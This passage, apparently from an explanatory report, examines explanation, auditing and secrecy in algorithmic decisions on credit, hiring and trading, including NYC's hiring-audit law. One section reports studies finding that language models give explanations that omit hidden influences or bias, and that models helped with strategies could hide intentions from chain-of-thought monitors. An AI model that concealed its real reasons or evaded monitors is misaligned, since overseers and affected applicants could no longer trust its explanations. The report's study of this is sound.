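Broader comparisons are more mixed. *Benchmarking State-of-the-Art Classification Algorithms for Credit Scoring* (Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues, 2015) tested 41 methods on eight sets of lending data. Several complex methods predicted defaults significantly better than logistic regression, the simple method lenders traditionally used. But there are better readable methods than logistic regression, such as *generalised additive models*, which draw a separate curve for each input and add up the results, so a person can inspect each curve. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues,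 2025) compared seven models of this type with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets, using 68,500 training runs, and concluded that there was no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability for data in tables.

An average across datasets can hide a loss that matters to a particular bank. If a black box is half a percentage point more accurate than a readable model, a bank that decides 100,000 applications a year would make 500 more mistakes a year by switching to the readable one, and some of those mistakes would be refusals of people like Nora. The bank would have to weigh them against the mistakes that staff and customers could find only by reading the model. The number of mistakes found this way is rarely available, and the apartment experiment suggests it may be lower than Rudin's argument implies.

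Readable models also become harder to read as they grow. Nora's formula has three inputs and she could check it with a calculator, but a credit model with 200 curves would take an expert days to go through. Simple models also generally do much worse on text, images and speech, where single words or pixels mean little on their own, so Rudin's argument has less force for a system that reads letters from claimants.

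### Language models that give their own reasons

A language model can explain its answers in readable English, and many models write out a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. A bank could ask a model to assess Nora's application and then send her the model's reasons. But the model produces those reasons in the same way as any other text, and they may leave out what determined its answer.

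Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that language models can give misleading explanations of their answers. In one test, they gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A, and the models then chose option A more often on new questions. In another, the user suggested a wrong answer, and the models' accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models' explanations almost never mentioned these influences and instead gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer.

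Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic ran a larger test on models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor thought the answer was C. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

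A model's explanation of its decisions can omit discrimination. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models to screen job applicants and changed only details that signalled race or gender. When the prompts included realistic context, with a company description and a demand to be selective, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of black and female applicants. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias, so a manager would not have detected it by reading the explanations.

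Tests without planted hints find much lower rates of unfaithful explanations. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pairs of opposite questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether river B is longer than river A. A model that answers "yes" to both, with a confident argument each time, cannot be reporting its real reasons in both. This happened in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

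The two results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are compatible because they measure different things. The 25% figure covers only cases in which the researchers planted an influence that worked, while the 0.04% figure counts open contradictions and misses any bias that produces consistent answers. For example, a lender that always marked down applicants from one district would pass the river test. All these figures come from models that their makers have since replaced, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is in current systems.

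Some tasks, such as long calculations, require a model to write out its steps. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) found that models could learn to hide their intentions in these tasks, but only with a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by people. However, a model can be prejudiced against an applicant's address without writing out any steps, so the reasons most likely to be missing from a refusal letter are the kind that applicants most need to know.

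A bank could change one fact at a time and rerun the assessment, as the hiring researchers did, instead of relying on stated reasons. This applies the counterfactual method to a language model and produces evidence about what the system does. Because a language model may give different answers to the same question, the bank would have to repeat each test many times.

### What financial supervisors accept

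Bank supervisors mainly want to know whether a bank understands its models well enough to control the risks. In *Managing Explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) reviewed supervisors' position and found that few rules dealt explicitly with explaining AI. Supervisors usually rely on general guidance about models, under which banks are expected to document how a model works, have independent staff check it and monitor its results. Banks find this hard to do properly with a model they cannot explain.

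The paper warns that methods such as SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals can be inaccurate and unstable, so similar customers may receive quite different explanations. It doesn't consider these methods sufficient, but it doesn't recommend banning models that nobody can fully explain. Supervisors could accept a less explainable model if it performs better and the bank manages the risk with other safeguards, such as closer monitoring, better control of data and human oversight. How much explanation they demand would depend on what the bank uses the model for.

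The paper is stricter about models that calculate *regulatory capital*, the money a bank's owners must have at stake to absorb losses. If such a model underestimates losses, the bank may fail. Supervisors could restrict complex models to certain kinds of lending, or set an output floor, a minimum amount of capital that applies whatever the model calculates. Like a trading limit, a floor works even if nobody understands why the model's figure is too low. If the floor is €80 million and the model produces €60 million, the bank must hold €80 million.

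This is a reasonable approach to the safety of banks, but it does less for their customers, who need reasons for individual decisions. American law separately requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2022 and 2023 that using a complex model did not excuse lenders from this duty. It withdrew that guidance in May 2025, but the legal duty remains, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

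Nora's bank could satisfy its supervisor and still be wrong about her. If its model predicts defaults accurately across 100,000 customers, monitoring will show nothing unusual, even though one of the missed payments on her file belongs to someone else. She could spot the error in a minute if the bank showed her the file.

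## Audits of hiring software and trading algorithms

An audit checks a system's behaviour, code, data or records against a stated standard. It can find problems that people cannot see in their own cases, such as a hiring program rejecting women more often than men. New York City has required audits of some hiring software since July 2023. Since 2018, trading firms in the EU have had to test their algorithms and assess them annually.

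### What an auditor can see

What an audit can find depends on the auditor's access to the system. New York's rules leave that open. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they largely let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. There are roughly three levels of access:

| Access | What the auditor can do | Failure it could catch in trading | Failure it could catch in hiring |
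|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Try out cases and compare past results | A router that buys more shares than the customer ordered | A tool that selects one group less often than another |
| Records and documents | Check tests, limits, instructions and logs | A loss limit that nothing enforces | An employer that relies on scores more than it admits |
| Code and data | Read the rule, rerun it and trace a result to its cause | Old code on one server, or a missing unit conversion | An input that stands in for race, or a fault in reading CVs |

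Testing outputs reveals only the faults the tester thinks to look for. At Knight Capital, a test order with the retail flag set to "yes" would have exposed the faulty router, but only if the tester had sent it to the eighth server. AXA Rosenberg's clients could see the effects of its coding error but not the cause.

Code audits have limits too, since reading all of Knight's software would not have shown that staff ignored the warning emails. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue that problems often start outside the model, in an organisation's purpose for using it or the assumptions its staff make. Even a thorough audit of one firm would probably miss the dangers behind the Flash Crash and algorithmic collusion, which depend on how several firms' programs interact.

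### Who must have an audit in New York

Local Law 144 covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to choose people for jobs or promotions in New York City. The tool must produce a simple output, such as a score or ranking, and "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer does one of three things:

- relies on the output alone;
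- gives it more weight than any other single factor;
- uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's decision.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. DCWP gave auditors an example of the third case, in which staff choose ten applicants to interview and software then removes those who are not a "good fit".

Two employers can use identical software and have different audit duties. An employer that gives the software's score 40% of the weight, and interviews and experience 30% each, needs an audit, but one that gives interviews 40% and the score 30% does not. Applicants cannot see these weights, and neither can DCWP unless it investigates.

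An employer covered by the law must have an independent auditor check the tool every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Candidates can ask for a different form of assessment, but the employer does not have to provide one unless another law requires it.

The law places these duties on employers, most of whom rent the software from another company. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, notes that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has access to the vendor's training data or the internal workings of its system. Most audits under the law therefore examine the system's outputs.

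### The impact ratio

Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), an audit must calculate how often the tool selects people of each sex and each race or ethnicity. It must also cover combinations, such as Black women. It then compares each group with the one selected most often:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

For example, suppose 700 people apply for a job and state their sex:

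| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 200 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Women | 300 | 135 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

Under the *four-fifths rule*, American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method disadvantages a group. This is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination. In the example, the women's ratio would fall below 0.8 if the tool selected fewer than 120 of them. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 can comply by publishing it, though the employer may be breaking other laws against discrimination.

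The ratio does not measure *validity*, which is whether the people a tool selects are better at the job. A program that chose applicants at random would score close to 1 for every large group. The ratio also doesn't detect errors that affect all groups equally. If software misread one CV in ten in every group, good applicants would lose interviews, but the ratio could still be 1. Nor does it show how the tool decides, so a rejected applicant could read the whole audit without learning which factors counted. The required calculation leaves out age and disability, and the auditor may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

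For tools that score applicants, the audit compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is then 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and these are 16 men and 4 women, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview, but the published audit would not show this.

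Missing data can also change the result. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, calculated how much. If *n* people in a group applied, the tool selected *s* of them and another *x* applicants did not state which group they belonged to, the group's true selection rate must lie in this range:

*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

The limits assume that all the unidentified applicants belonged to the group. In the earlier example, suppose another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 135/400, or about 0.34. If it selected them all, the rate would be 235/400, or about 0.59. With the men's rate fixed at 0.50, the true ratio behind the published 0.90 could be anywhere from 0.68 to 1.18.

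Of the 116 audits that Gerchick and colleagues analysed, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Among the ratios whose limits the researchers could calculate, 70% could have been below 0.8 if the missing applicants all came from one group, which is unlikely. When the researchers assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure fell to 28%.

Some audits did not use data from the employer's own applicants. The rules let an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and readers often could not tell how much came from the employer that published the audit. Auditors can also use test data when there is too little real data, and about 16% of the reports did so. In some of these, the scores came from a random number generator, so applicants could learn nothing about the tool from those audits.

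### A search for published audits

For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students searched employers' websites in October and November 2023 as if they were looking for a job. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer.

| Employers | Number searched | Published an audit | Published a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
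| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such software, might have decided that its software was not covered, or might have hidden the audit somewhere the students didn't look. It might also have sent the notice by email, which the students would have missed because they did not apply for jobs. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

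They also emailed employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. The law had led one employer to stop using automated tools for jobs in New York, though this did not necessarily benefit applicants. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell students, so the results may not hold for warehouses or restaurants.

Employers have a reason not to publish a bad audit result, because rejected applicants could use it in a discrimination lawsuit. *Null Compliance* reports that several auditors described clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is about $547,500 a year, and a lawsuit could cost much more. An employer could therefore decide it is cheaper to break the law, or to avoid finding out whether its tool discriminates.

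Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that the students' search found were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues, who collected audits until November 2024, found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because each audit contains many ratios and needs only one below 0.8 to count. The nine low ratios in the first study could have come from as many as nine of its 13 distinct reports. All the low ratios in the larger study came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone.

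Neither study can show whether the law has reduced discrimination, because the published audits are probably better than average and nobody has a comparable set from before the law.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% never reached DCWP.

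The Comptroller's staff had access to the same public documents as DCWP, so the difference came from how carefully each looked. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations. Vilda Vera Mayuga, its commissioner at the time, had told the City Council that June that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). Mayuga also said DCWP had not received many complaints. The lack of complaints is weak evidence that employers were complying, because applicants often can't tell that a tool has assessed them, and most of the Comptroller's test calls were misrouted.

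DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. One was to interview employers and, where appropriate, ask for demonstrations of their tools, which would give DCWP more to work from than the published summaries.

The agency has become more active in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. Hoodline (2026) reported that in May a council member proposed an AI oversight office within DCWP that would take complaints from the public. More staff could correct the poor reviews, but would not change what the impact ratio measures or who decides whether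 a tool is covered.

Since January 2026, Illinois's human rights law has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice of AI use, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). Employers cannot comply just by publishing an unfavorable audit result.

### Rules for trading algorithms

The American market access rule that Knight broke is mainly about limits on orders. The EU's equivalent, RTS 6, puts more emphasis on testing. A firm must test a new or substantially changed algorithm away from the live market and then introduce it cautiously, with limits on, for example, the number of orders it can send. The firm must also be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once.

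Every year the firm must assess its algorithms, controls and procedures. Its risk staff write a report, its internal auditors check it and its senior managers approve it. As part of the assessment, the firm tests whether its systems can cope with twice the highest number of messages they handled in the previous six months.

RTS 6 relies on the firm's own staff, who have full access to the code, while New York relies on outsiders who see little beyond the results. The staff can more easily find a fault like AXA Rosenberg's, but they have more reason to keep quiet about it.

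Britain kept these rules after Brexit. In August 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published a review of controls at firms that trade with their own money. It found improvements since its previous review in 2018, but also weaknesses in some firms' annual assessments and in compliance staff's technical knowledge. The review is evidence about whether firms follow the rules. Testing whether the rules prevent accidents would require counting failures before and after they took effect, and firms have little reason to publicise small failures.

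A mistake at Citigroup in London shows that trading controls can give only partial protection. In May 2022 a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares accidentally created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but an algorithm sold about $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024. The controls prevented a much larger loss, but a simple limit on the total size of the order would have prevented any loss.

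India's securities regulator, SEBI, issued rules in February 2025 for algorithms that small investors use. They divide algorithms into two classes:

- **White box.** The logic is disclosed, and the user can replicate it. An example is a program that buys a share whenever its average price over 20 days rises above its average over 50 days.
- **Black box.** The user does not know the logic and cannot replicate it.

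The company that sells a black-box algorithm may understand it fully. The seller must register as a research analyst, keep a detailed research report on each black-box algorithm, and register the algorithm again if its logic changes. Brokers need an exchange's approval for every algorithm, black-box or not, and each order carries a tag that lets the exchange trace it to the algorithm that sent it.

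Investors can use the classes to see whether they can check a strategy themselves, but not to judge how dangerous it is. A white-box program can lose money quickly if someone installs it badly, as happened with Knight's router. The tags may be more useful in an emergency, because an exchange can use them to find and stop a runaway program without understanding it. SEBI's rules are too new for a comparison of failures before and after them to show much.

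### How operators can manipulate an audit

An operator can rig a system so that it behaves well only when it is being tested. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and pollute less during it. Researchers had exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. A hiring tool could similarly be programmed to detect an auditor's batch of CVs that were identical except for the names, and to treat those candidates equally. The rigged lending model detected the artificial cases used by LIME and SHAP in much the same way.

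The best defence against cheating in an audit is to compare the test results with real decisions. If a tool treats invented men and women equally but selects real women half as often as real men, the auditor should investigate. The gap does not prove cheating, because it may have an innocent cause, such as differences in experience. The comparison also requires records of real decisions that the operator has not altered.

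Most operators have a simpler option, because they can influence what goes into the audit. Suppose an auditor could use any of four periods of hiring data, each with an independent 50% chance of producing a ratio above 0.8. There is about a 94% chance that at least one would do so, and the employer could publish that one. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcing agency, which would keep them all in a public collection. This would stop employers from quietly replacing old results, but an audit the employer never submitted would stay hidden unless auditors also had to report which audits they had done.

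### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a company for work has a reason to please it. New York City's definition of independence, reproduced in AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, excludes anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, or who has an employment relationship with the employer or vendor during the audit. It also excludes auditors with a financial interest in either company. The employer still chooses the auditor and can hire a different one next year.

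Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that declared whether tools had "passed" its standards, even when data on most applicants' race or sex was missing. They found no published audit in which the auditor failed a tool. Employers may have chosen not to publish failed audits, so this doesn't prove that the auditor was too lenient.

Better evidence comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in which some factories chose and paid their own environmental auditors, as usual. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. New York could try the same arrangement for hiring software. However, even an honest auditor of a hiring tool would lack the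 vendor's code and many applicants' details, whereas a pollution auditor can measure a factory's emissions directly.

### Audits that go out of date

If developers retrain a program every month, a yearly audit examines one version in twelve. Aldridge and Krawciw argue that the usual controls in finance assume a model will behave consistently between checks, which is not true of models that keep learning. A trading firm may also rent part of its system from a supplier, and the supplier's upgrade can change the firm's trades without setting off any alarm. Of the 75 large American money managers that disclosed in regulatory filings that they use AI, only 24 reported a formal policy for governing it.

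In New York, the audits rarely make clear which version of a tool they cover. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023 but follow-ups from 2024 for only 13 of them. Some employers or auditors overwrote the old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. Without version numbers, readers could not tell whether a ratio had changed because the tool was different or because different people had applied.

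Testing every new version, as RTS 6 requires for substantial changes, only partly addresses the problem. Even a perfect audit of Knight's new code would not have revealed the danger, which came from the server that did not receive that code.

Continuous monitoring could catch some of these changes. Aldridge and Krawciw propose tracking how much a trading program's results depend on information about costs, a quantity they call regret, and raising an alarm if it moves away from its level at the last full check. Someone who can see only the costs and the program's decisions can calculate their covariance, a measure of how closely they move together. The covariance is never less than the regret, and for one common type of portfolio program it is exactly twice the regret. Someone who can also rerun the program's decisions can calculate the exact regret without seeing inside the model. So far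 the evidence comes from synthetic data. An alarm would show only that the program had changed, and staff would still have to find out whether the change was harmful.

### Keeping records that others can review

Cobbe and colleagues want organisations to keep records of the whole decision process, so that a regulator or court can review it later. The records would cover why the organisation commissioned the system, how it chose the training data, what the test results were, how staff used the system's output and what happened to the people affected. For a hiring tool, the records could show that managers rejected everyone with a low score, even though the employer had told New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection that the score was a minor factor.

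Cobbe and colleagues use the term "unwitting opacity" for cases where staff don't think to record something because they don't realise it will matter. This adds to Burrell's three causes of opacity and fits several failures where nobody was hiding anything. Arkansas, for example, reportedly lost the data it had used to set people's hours of care. But an organisation can also record too much, which invades people's privacy and makes the useful facts harder to find.

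*Pramana* (2026) proposes a more detailed record for AI agents. A hiring system would store each claim it makes about a candidate, and the claim's source, as it runs, so an auditor would not have to reconstruct the scores from logs afterwards. If the system rejected someone for lacking a licence, the candidate could check the source and point out that the system had read the wrong line of the CV. The record would be less useful if every claim was correct but the system gave too much weight to one of them.

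Someone must also act on records in time for them to prevent harm. Knight's warning emails could have helped a reviewer reconstruct the accident the next day, but they could have prevented the loss only if an employee had understood them that morning and had the authority to disconnect the router.

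## Secrecy, gaming and a proposed test for disclosure

Auditors and courts can review only what an operator gives them, and operators often prefer to disclose little. They usually argue that people would game a published rule, or that competitors would copy it. Both happen, but secrecy also protects operators whose systems are badly designed.

### The case for keeping rules secret

Checks for money laundering are an example of rules that stop working once people know them. Suppose a bank's software flags anyone who pays in more than $8,000 in cash in a week. If the bank published that figure, a drug dealer would pay in $7,900. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, a threshold anyone can look up, and splitting deposits to stay below it is common enough that Congress made it a crime. Banks therefore add checks that customers don't know about.

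The law requires some of this secrecy. An American bank that reports a transaction as suspicious must not tell the customer about the report, and Britain has a similar offence called tipping off. An innocent customer who sold a car for cash may therefore lose their account without learning why, and never get the chance to show the bank the receipt.

De Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, explains why publication damages some systems and improves others. If a hotel learns that cleanliness counts towards its rating, it will clean its rooms, which is what guests wanted. By contrast, a lending model may use card habits only because they predicted repayment among past customers, and an applicant who copies those habits does not become a safer borrower. De Laat adds that publishing training data could expose private details, that rivals could benefit,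 and that few people could interpret a complex model anyway. He concludes that, for now, only oversight bodies should see everything.

### How strong the two defences are

Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, call blanket claims about gaming "over-blown". In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), the same two law professors list four conditions that must all hold before a disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming:

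1. The system relies on an imperfect stand-in for what the operator really wants to know.
2. The disclosure concerns something people can change.
3. Changing it costs them less than they gain.
4. The change does not make them more deserving of the result.

Their example is a charity that wants to hire people devoted to community service. If it looks for ten hours of volunteering, applicants can easily fake devotion. If it looks for ten hours a week over five years, it can publish the rule safely, because hardly anyone would do that much unpaid work just to get the job. This is why accurate rules are usually hard to game.

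There are exceptions. If only gang members use a certain hideout, visiting it is excellent evidence of membership, but the gang can move as soon as it learns the police are watching. The cash limit is similar, since a launderer can easily change the size of a deposit.

Secrecy does not always prevent gaming. Uber drivers worked out parts of the company's system together in online forums, and campaigners in Germany collected people's credit data to reconstruct SCHUFA's secret formula.

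The usual argument for trade secrets is that a company will not invest in a better system if rivals can copy it for nothing. Cofone and Strandburg accept this for accurate commercial systems but think operators overuse it. A rival can normally buy a product and take it apart, which limits how long a secret lasts, but it cannot do this with a credit model, whose results go to thousands of separate applicants. The lender may also have collected the training data as a by-product of its ordinary business, so it may have invested less in the model than the argument assumes. The argument is weakest for a system that a public agency built or commissioned, because taxpayers have already paid for it. Idaho called its home-care formula a trade secret even though it had no obvious competitor.

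### What mathematical models say about secrecy

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) shows that a firm can make more mistakes by hiding its rule. Suppose a lender wants to accept everyone whose true score is at least 50, but applicants can easily inflate their scores by up to 10 points, so the lender sets the bar at 60. If it publishes the bar, everyone with a true score of at least 50 meets it and gets a loan, while everyone else falls short.

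If the lender hides the cutoff score, applicants have to guess it from what happened to people they know. Someone with a true score of 52 who guesses 55 raises their score by three points and is still below the cutoff. Someone with a true score of 57 who guesses 70 thinks the loan is out of reach and adds nothing. The lender refuses both, although both deserved loans.

The researchers define the *price of opacity* as:

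err(*f*, *f̂*) − err(*f*, *f*)

If a lender applies a rule *f* and applicants respond to their guess at it, *f̂*, the share of wrong decisions is err(*f*, *f̂*). When the rule is public, that share is err(*f*, *f*). Secrecy provably increases errors if the share of decisions it changes is more than twice err(*f*, *f*). For example, if the lender gets 5% of decisions wrong with a public rule and secrecy changes 12% of decisions, it can correct at most the original 5%, so at least 7% must be new mistakes.

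In a simulation based on 20,222 loan requests from the American lending site Prosper, keeping the decision rule secret raised its error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen only a few other people's results, and still by about 4 points when they had seen 4,096. Applicants with few contacts on the site were more likely to guess the rule badly and miss out on loans they deserved.

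The result depends on the lender raising its bar as if applicants knew the rule, while hiding it from them. A lender that relied on secrecy could leave the bar at 50. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases in which secrecy reduced errors. Their Prosper simulation treated the site's own credit grades as the correct answers, so the simulation does not show who would have repaid.

*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models people who cannot see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of earlier ones. If each rule counts γ times as much as the one that followed it, the decision-maker's worst-case number of mistakes can grow by a factor of about 1 / (1 − γ), or ten when γ is 0.9. The model assumes that the decision-maker always learns the correct answer afterwards, but a lender never learns whether the people it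 refuses would have repaid.

A firm might also gain by publishing a rule that everyone then games. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) models an employer that cannot observe talent directly. The employer judges applicants by their education, which makes people more productive, and by a second trait that is merely more common among talented people, such as wearing glasses. Applicants don't know about the second trait unless the employer reveals it. If it does, everyone buys glasses and the trait no longer helps identify talent. Talented applicants may then need more education to stand out, which would make them more productive employees.

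Suppose half of 100 applicants are talented. A talented worker produces 160, education adds 40 to anyone's output, and the wage is 100. Eighty percent of the talented applicants wear glasses, as do 20% of the others.

| Rule | Who gets more education | Who gets hired | Employer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | Nobody | 40 talented, 10 others | 1,400 |
| Published | Only the talented | 50 talented | 5,000 |
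| Published | Everyone | 50 talented, 50 others | 2,000 |
| Published | Nobody | Nobody | 0 |

The cost of education determines which published result occurs. If education added only 30 to output, the employer would gain 1,000 in the third row and would do better to keep the rule secret.

Applicants often lose when the employer gains. In the second row, suppose education costs each talented applicant 60. Under the secret rule, each had an 80% chance of earning 100 without studying, worth 80 on average. Under the disclosed rule, each earns 100 but spends 60 on education, which leaves 40. Wang and colleagues also found conditions in which both sides gain, but their model is not based on data and assumes that applicants cannot guess the hidden trait.

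An operator can also publish part of a rule. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) models an operator that announces several possible rules and privately chooses one. For example, an employer might say that an interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, so a candidate has to prepare for both to be sure of passing. Hikri and Rosenfeld found that the most accurate policy is generally between full disclosure and full secrecy. But keeping more rules possible means that qualified people need more effort to be certain of success, so a regulator might limit how vague the announcement can be.

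These models give different results mainly because they assume different behaviour. Ghalme's applicants act on a guess, Shao's follow old rules, and Hikri and Rosenfeld's change nothing unless success is certain. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026), which simulates ride-hailing drivers with language models, found that the effect of disclosure also depends on how the platform assigns trips. The models therefore show that an operator needs evidence for its claim that secrecy makes decisions more accurate, but they do not justify publishing every rule.

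### Operators as agents of the public

In economics, a *principal-agent problem* arises when one party acts for another but has different interests and better information. Cofone and Strandburg treat the public as the principal and operators as its agents. This description fits a benefits agency naturally, and they extend it to private lenders and employers because the law gives those firms duties to the public, such as not discriminating. A lender might reply that it works for its shareholders, and Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge that people dispute how far such duties go.

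Their argument still identifies a real conflict of interest. Suppose a lender earns €100 when a customer repays and loses €1,000 when one defaults. If *p* is the chance of repayment, the lender profits on average only if:

100 × *p* > 1,000 × (1 − *p*)

The lender will refuse anyone whose chance of repaying is below about 91%, including many people who would have repaid. That may be reasonable for a car loan, but it may be too cautious for a student loan, because the lender does not count how the student's education benefits other people.

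An operator may also have little reason to correct mistakes that do not harm it. An employer with plenty of good applicants hardly notices when its software rejects one of them. Secrecy then hides the poor design and gives the operator a respectable reason not to discuss it.

Cofone and Strandburg propose that operators of important systems publish their rates of false positives and false negatives, and how their decisions are distributed across social groups. This information would not show applicants how to cheat or rivals how to build the system. Secrecy is less worrying if mistakes are rare for every group. If mistakes are common, there is little worth protecting, and the operator should usually disclose much more. Between these extremes, a large imbalance between the two kinds of mistake, or a gap between groups, creates a presumption in favour of disclosure, and the operator must justify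 the pattern or reveal more about the system.

### Two lenders with the same accuracy

Ash and Birch are imaginary lenders considering the same 1,000 local and 1,000 immigrant applicants. In each group, 500 would repay and 500 would default.

| Lender and group | Refused but would have repaid | Accepted but would default | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash, locals | 100 | 100 | 80% |
| Ash, immigrants | 100 | 100 | 80% |
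| Birch, locals | 50 | 150 | 80% |
| Birch, immigrants | 170 | 30 | 80% |

The accuracy figures are identical, even within each group. But Birch refuses 34% of the immigrants who would have repaid and only 10% of the locals who would have repaid.

Ash's figures don't create a presumption against it, though it might still be spending too little on accuracy. If it wants to keep its formula secret, it should explain why applicants would be more likely to game the formula than to use it to correct mistakes. If it can, it has a fair case for withholding the parts that people could easily manipulate.

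Birch has to explain the gap. It might say that immigrants have short credit histories, so its model gives many of them a middling score just below the cut-off. That could be true and would explain the gap. A regulator should then ask whether Birch could have used rent payments as well, and what that would have cost. Birch would also struggle to argue that gaming is its main concern, since it already accepts 30% of the locals who will default.

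A gap in error rates between groups does not prove that a system is badly designed. Suppose a score puts applicants into two bands, and in both groups 80% of the upper band and 20% of the lower band would repay. The lender accepts only the upper band, which contains 500 of the 1,000 locals and 250 of the 1,000 immigrants. It wrongly refuses 100 of the 500 locals who would have repaid, or 20%, and 150 of the 350 immigrants, or 43%. The gap arises because fewer immigrants are in the upper band, even though each band has the same repayment rate in both groups. This is a good reason to let the operator respond before anyone concludes that the system is biased.

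### Mistakes that nobody sees

Birch could not produce its own row of the table. It would see the 180 defaults among the people it accepted, but it would never learn that 220 of the 1,040 people it refused would have repaid. Its records would therefore not show wrongful refusals, the mistakes that hurt applicants most. Testing the model on past customers does not solve this, because Birch had accepted all of them.

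Cofone and Strandburg reply that an operator that cannot estimate its errors has already failed a minimum standard, and that requiring the figures would make operators collect them. In the meantime, regulators could compare decisions across groups. Birch, for example, accepts 60% of locals and 36% of immigrants, an impact ratio of 0.6. New York's hiring law does not make employers explain a low ratio, so the proposal would add a consequence for having one.

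Birch could measure the hidden mistakes by lending to some of the people it would normally refuse. If it chose 100 at random from each group, about 13 locals and 27 immigrants would repay, which would reveal the difference. The other 160 would default, costing Birch roughly €160,000 on the earlier figures, and some of them would be worse off for having borrowed. A court could hardly release defendants at random for the same purpose. In home care, no later event reveals how many hours someone should have received, so experienced nurses would have to reassess a sample of cases in depth.

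Someone other than the operator should choose the sample used to calculate error rates. Cofone and Strandburg propose that developers calculate the rates and publish their methods, but New York's audits showed that a company that benefits from a favorable result has some freedom in choosing the data.

### Operators who do not know their own rules

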